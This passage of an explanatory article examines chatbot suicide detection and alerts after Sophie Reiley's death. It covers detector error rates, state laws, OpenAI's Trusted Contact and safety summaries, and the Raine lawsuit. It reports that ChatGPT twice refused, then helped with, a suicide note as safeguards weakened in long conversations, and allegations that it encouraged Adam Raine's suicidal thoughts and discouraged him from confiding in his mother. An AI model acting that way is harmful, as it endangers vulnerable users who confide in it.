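Human reviewers could remove many of the false alerts. If each case took five minutes (another invented figure), reviewing the alerts in the middle row of the table would take about 4,400 people working full time. They would be reading strangers' private conversations, and nearly half of those strangers would not have expressed any suicidal plan or intent.

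Real detectors may not perform as well as the invented one. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a 2026 article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Language models recognise explicit statements fairly well but often miss passive ones. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, though not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson also worries that a system could flag ordinary frustration and trigger an intrusive response. Sophie's message in November was explicit, so a detector would probably have caught it.

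Detecting suicidal users also creates a legal conflict, because a company has to infer a user's mental state and keep sensitive data about it, while privacy laws in states such as Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of inferred health information.

Hanson reports that nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and connect them with crisis resources such as 988. As she describes them, these laws don't require chatbots to alert a third party. ChatGPT gave Sophie the 988 number without any such law, so these laws would not have produced the step that Reiley thinks was missing.

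### Who should receive an alert?

Cheon and colleagues distinguish reports to state authorities from alerts to guardians, crisis services or a contact the user has chosen. They argue that an alert mostly leads to care, while a report to the police can become evidence in an investigation.

In October 2026 the researchers collected the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 documents. Three of them judged each company against criteria such as how serious and imminent a danger must be before the company contacts the police. They agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments and settled the rest by majority. None of the six companies disclosed the specific facts that decide whether it makes a report, and none said that it tells the user afterwards. Only OpenAI limited police reports to threats against others. The other companies' documents do not rule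 out sending the police a conversation about self-harm.

The study covers only what companies publish, so it can't show how often they contact the police or whether they have stricter rules internally. But a user deciding whether to confide can see only the published policies. Companies can be more specific, since OpenAI and Meta say which conversations can lead to an alert and who reviews them.

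Cheon and colleagues recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the danger, rather than to the police. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and fear of coercion can keep people from seeking help. They don't make this a strict requirement, partly because HIPAA permits clinicians to tell the police.

The best-known disputes about reporting chatbot users to the police concern threats to others. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, and Florida police arrested her. As in *Tarasoff*, the reason for breaking a confidence in these cases is to protect someone else, so they give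 little guidance on what to do when the user is the only person in danger.

Relatives are not always the right people to tell either. Sophie's parents would have come at once, as they did in December, but another user's family might have contributed to the crisis. A company cannot easily know whether it has, so it makes sense to let users choose the contact, as the optional Trusted Contact feature does.

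Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that companies could instead work with services such as 988 so that a trained person joins the conversation and asks what is going on. This need not involve telling the user's family or the police, and it would probably discourage fewer people than an alert sent without their knowledge. Sophie could have refused to talk to the counsellor, but the counsellor could at least have asked why she was hiding her plan from her therapist. Staffing would be difficult because, at the error rates in the middle row of the table, counsellors would have to join about two million conversations a week. Companies would need either a much higher threshold for bringing in a counsellor or a very large new crisis service.

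## What did OpenAI change, and how are adults treated differently from teenagers?

OpenAI told Reiley for her essay that it was developing tools to detect when users were in distress. About a year later, its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including "warning signs that emerge over time". She added that OpenAI had kept improving ChatGPT's replies with advice from mental health experts. OpenAI did not link a particular change to Sophie's death in either statement.

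The essay's influence is hard to separate from that of the lawsuit over Adam Raine. The essay appeared on 18 August 2025, and Adam's parents sued on 26 August. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the first detailed account of the company's plans, came out the same day as the lawsuit. It mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but names nobody. OpenAI also wrote that it had discussed the subject "a few weeks ago", so some of the work probably predated the essay. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported the company's plans for the next 120 days and described both cases as background. The parental controls in those plans address the Raines' complaint much more directly than Reiley's. Her essay may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but no published source credits it with any particular feature.

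OpenAI admitted in its August post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. This could explain why the chatbot in Sophie's log twice refused to write a suicide note and then helped with one. Another possible explanation is that Sophie worded her last request differently.

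### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police, according to the same post, was "to respect people's privacy".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an exception a few weeks later in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. If young people talk seriously about suicide and "we cannot get in touch with the parents, we do call authorities", he said, according to Fox News. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that he called this "very reasonable" but not yet final, and that it was unclear which authorities the company would call. Altman also estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by it. He based this estimate on worldwide suicides rather than ChatGPT's records. He started from about 15,000 a week and assumed that ChatGPT's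 users, roughly a tenth of the world's population, accounted for a tenth of them.

OpenAI announced a version of the exception later that month. The company would alert "parents or authorities" to imminent risks involving teenagers, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users*.

The policy for adults has not changed. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For users at risk of suicide, it lists crisis resources, alerts to parents and a forthcoming contact feature for adults. Cheon and colleagues' review shows that this was still the policy in October 2026. If an adult sent ChatGPT Sophie's November message today, OpenAI's published policy would not lead it to call the police. The policy for teenagers is less clear,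 because OpenAI doesn't mention police reports for self-harm in either the April post or its August 2026 announcement of a teenage version of ChatGPT.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began alerting parents in autumn 2025. If a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, the parent may receive a message when an automated system and human reviewers find signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations.

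Adults got a voluntary equivalent on 7 May 2026, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works in six steps:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. An automated system looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
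4. If it finds one, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start that conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details or transcripts.

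The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

Sophie did not intend to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts, so she probably would not have gone into the settings in November and chosen a person for OpenAI to tell. But if she had named her best friend months earlier, when she was well, the system would probably have detected her message, because it was explicit. The persona prompt that created Harry might not have prevented this, since it gave instructions to the chatbot and not to OpenAI's monitoring system or reviewers.

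ChatGPT would then have warned Sophie, which is fair to the user but also gives someone hiding something a chance to keep it hidden. She could have removed her friend from the settings, though OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether that would stop a notice already under review. If the notice had gone out, her friend would have learned that something was wrong, but not that Sophie had a plan and a date. Sophie might have reassured her friend, as she reassured her parents in December.

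The feature might have helped more after the crisis of 14 December. Her parents knew by then that she had been suicidal, and they could have asked her to name one of them as her contact. She could have refused, but that would have given them reason to worry.

Holly Wilcox, the suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that Trusted Contact was "kind of a small step in the right direction." She noted that a user can switch to an account with no contact. If the chosen person does not accept the invitation, the rejection could put more strain on someone who is already struggling. Her broadest objection is that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but did not say how many people had signed up or how often it had sent a notice.

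OpenAI defends leaving the choice to users by arguing that contact with other people protects against suicide and that people accept help more easily from someone they trust. Its announcement quotes Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, who thinks people may find it easier to seek help if they have already freely chosen someone to turn to. Requiring a contact might also drive away the people who most want secrecy. But OpenAI could keep the feature voluntary and still reach more people by asking every adult to name a contact or decline when they open an account. Most people would then make the decision before a crisis.

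### What OpenAI's tests show

An alert depends on ChatGPT or the monitoring system detecting the danger, which is harder when the signs are spread over weeks. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI described its work on this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier messages. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation, where a request might otherwise seem harmless.

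The company tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within a single long conversation, performance improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

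These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the changes. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first would leave most responses unsafe. The lower accuracy score also matters, since a mistaken note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect later, unrelated conversations.

GPT-5.5 did poorly in the study by Peart and colleagues, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the study used much subtler cues and OpenAI focused on acute danger.

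A safety summary might have carried Sophie's November plan into later conversations. When she asked for a list of things to do for herself after the December crisis, ChatGPT could have taken the plan into account instead of treating the request as routine. However, OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited, unspecified time, and Sophie died about three months after describing the plan. The summaries are also available only to the chatbot, so her parents still would not have known about the plan.

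### How the Raine case differs

Adam Raine, who was 16, began telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in November 2024, according to his parents' complaint. Sophie, who was 29, described her plan to Harry the same month. Both families discovered the conversations only after the deaths, and ChatGPT reportedly helped with a suicide note in both cases.

The chatbot's alleged conduct was otherwise very different. Adam's parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Harry urged Sophie to reach out to someone, and the published extracts don't show it encouraging her to die. The Raines accuse ChatGPT of making things worse, while Reiley mainly objects that it did too little and made it easier for her daughter to keep her secret.

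The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. If that is true, OpenAI could already detect some users in danger while Sophie was alive or shortly after her death, but it lacked a procedure for acting on the warnings. Nobody has reported whether the system also flagged Sophie's messages.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also pointed out that Adam had described suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. That history is relevant to what caused his death, but the number of referrals is a weaker defence, because Sophie's case shows that a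 user can receive good advice and ignore it.

The Raine case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused harm but not that OpenAI was careless. Reiley, who chose not to sue, has sided with the families on this question by calling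 ChatGPT a faulty consumer product.

The lawsuits involve adults as well as teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion that lists five people who died, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Public authorities have focused more on children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over allegedly unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, and that they emphasised the company's assurances to parents.

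### Why protections for teenagers would not have covered Sophie

OpenAI also emphasizes minors in its statements and products. When Scripps News asked the company for comment on a story that opened with Sophie's death, its spokesperson replied that "minors deserve strong protections, especially in sensitive moments".

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. This version has stricter rules on self-harm and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive safety alerts.

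None of this would have applied to Sophie, who was 29. A perfect age check would have identified her as an adult and given her the ordinary version of ChatGPT, and her parents had no right to link her account to theirs. Even for teenagers, the alerts work only if a parent sees a reason to set them up. The newest family in the San Francisco litigation lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026, months after parental controls became available. His father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had not been worried about ChatGPT.

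There are good reasons for treating adults differently. Parents are responsible for a child's care and usually take part in decisions about treatment, so an alert reaches people who already have a duty to act on it. An adult can normally choose a doctor, refuse treatment and keep both decisions from her family. If OpenAI contacted her parents without her consent, it would take away a choice that her own therapist would usually respect.

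Respect for autonomy still allows some interventions. The law lets doctors hold some adults in hospital against their will when they are in immediate danger, partly because a suicidal crisis can distort a person's judgment. Sophie wrote that she did not want to carry out her plan, so a feature that helped her act on her wish to live would also have respected her autonomy.

### What the law requires

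State laws cover adults more often than the public debate suggests, but they require operators to refer users to help, not to alert a third party. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The rule covers users of any age, and minors receive extra protections such as regular reminders to take a break.

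Whether the law covers ChatGPT is less certain. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A general-purpose chatbot that acted as Harry for months could fit that description. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis referral for users of any age, but it applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. That fits Sophie's case less well, because Harry came from a Reddit prompt rather than from OpenAI.

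Other states have since passed similar laws. According to Hanson, Oregon requires operators to detect an "intent" to self-harm as well as explicit statements, and Connecticut will require them to follow clinical best practice when they respond. She says California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, while attorneys general generally enforce the laws elsewhere. None of the laws sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

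Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 that would ban chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, Scripps News reported. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human at the start of every conversation and every 30 minutes. This requirement resembles Reiley's request for frequent reminders and could have applied to Sophie's conversations. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage suicide, though nobody has accused Harry of that.

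| Law or bill | Covers adults? | Covers general-purpose chatbots? | Requires a crisis referral? | Requires a third-party alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | If they meet the definition of a companion | Yes | No |
| New York | Yes | If designed to simulate a relationship | Yes | No |
| Later state laws | Generally | Depends on each definition | Yes | None reported |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Disclosure rules, but not the ban | Disclosure rules, at least | No | No |

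Some critics think that such laws will make chatbots worse at helping people. In Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh argue that companies cannot reliably predict which conversations will end in a death. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives companies a reason to send a hotline number at any mention of distress, or to end the chat. Either response can deepen a person's shame, especially if the person already knows about the hotline and wanted to talk. Miers and Yeh suggest protecting companies from some lawsuits so that they can develop better support, including systems in which an AI detects risk and a trained person steps in.

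The evidence so far does not show chatbots defaulting to automatic referrals, though the argument identifies a real danger and Sophie's log shows how little a hotline number may achieve. The newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested repeated their referrals less than older ones, even though lawsuits were increasing. California's law lets people sue only if a violation injured them. OpenAI faces greater legal risk from ordinary negligence and product liability claims like the Raines', and sending a hotline number does not guarantee that a company will win those.
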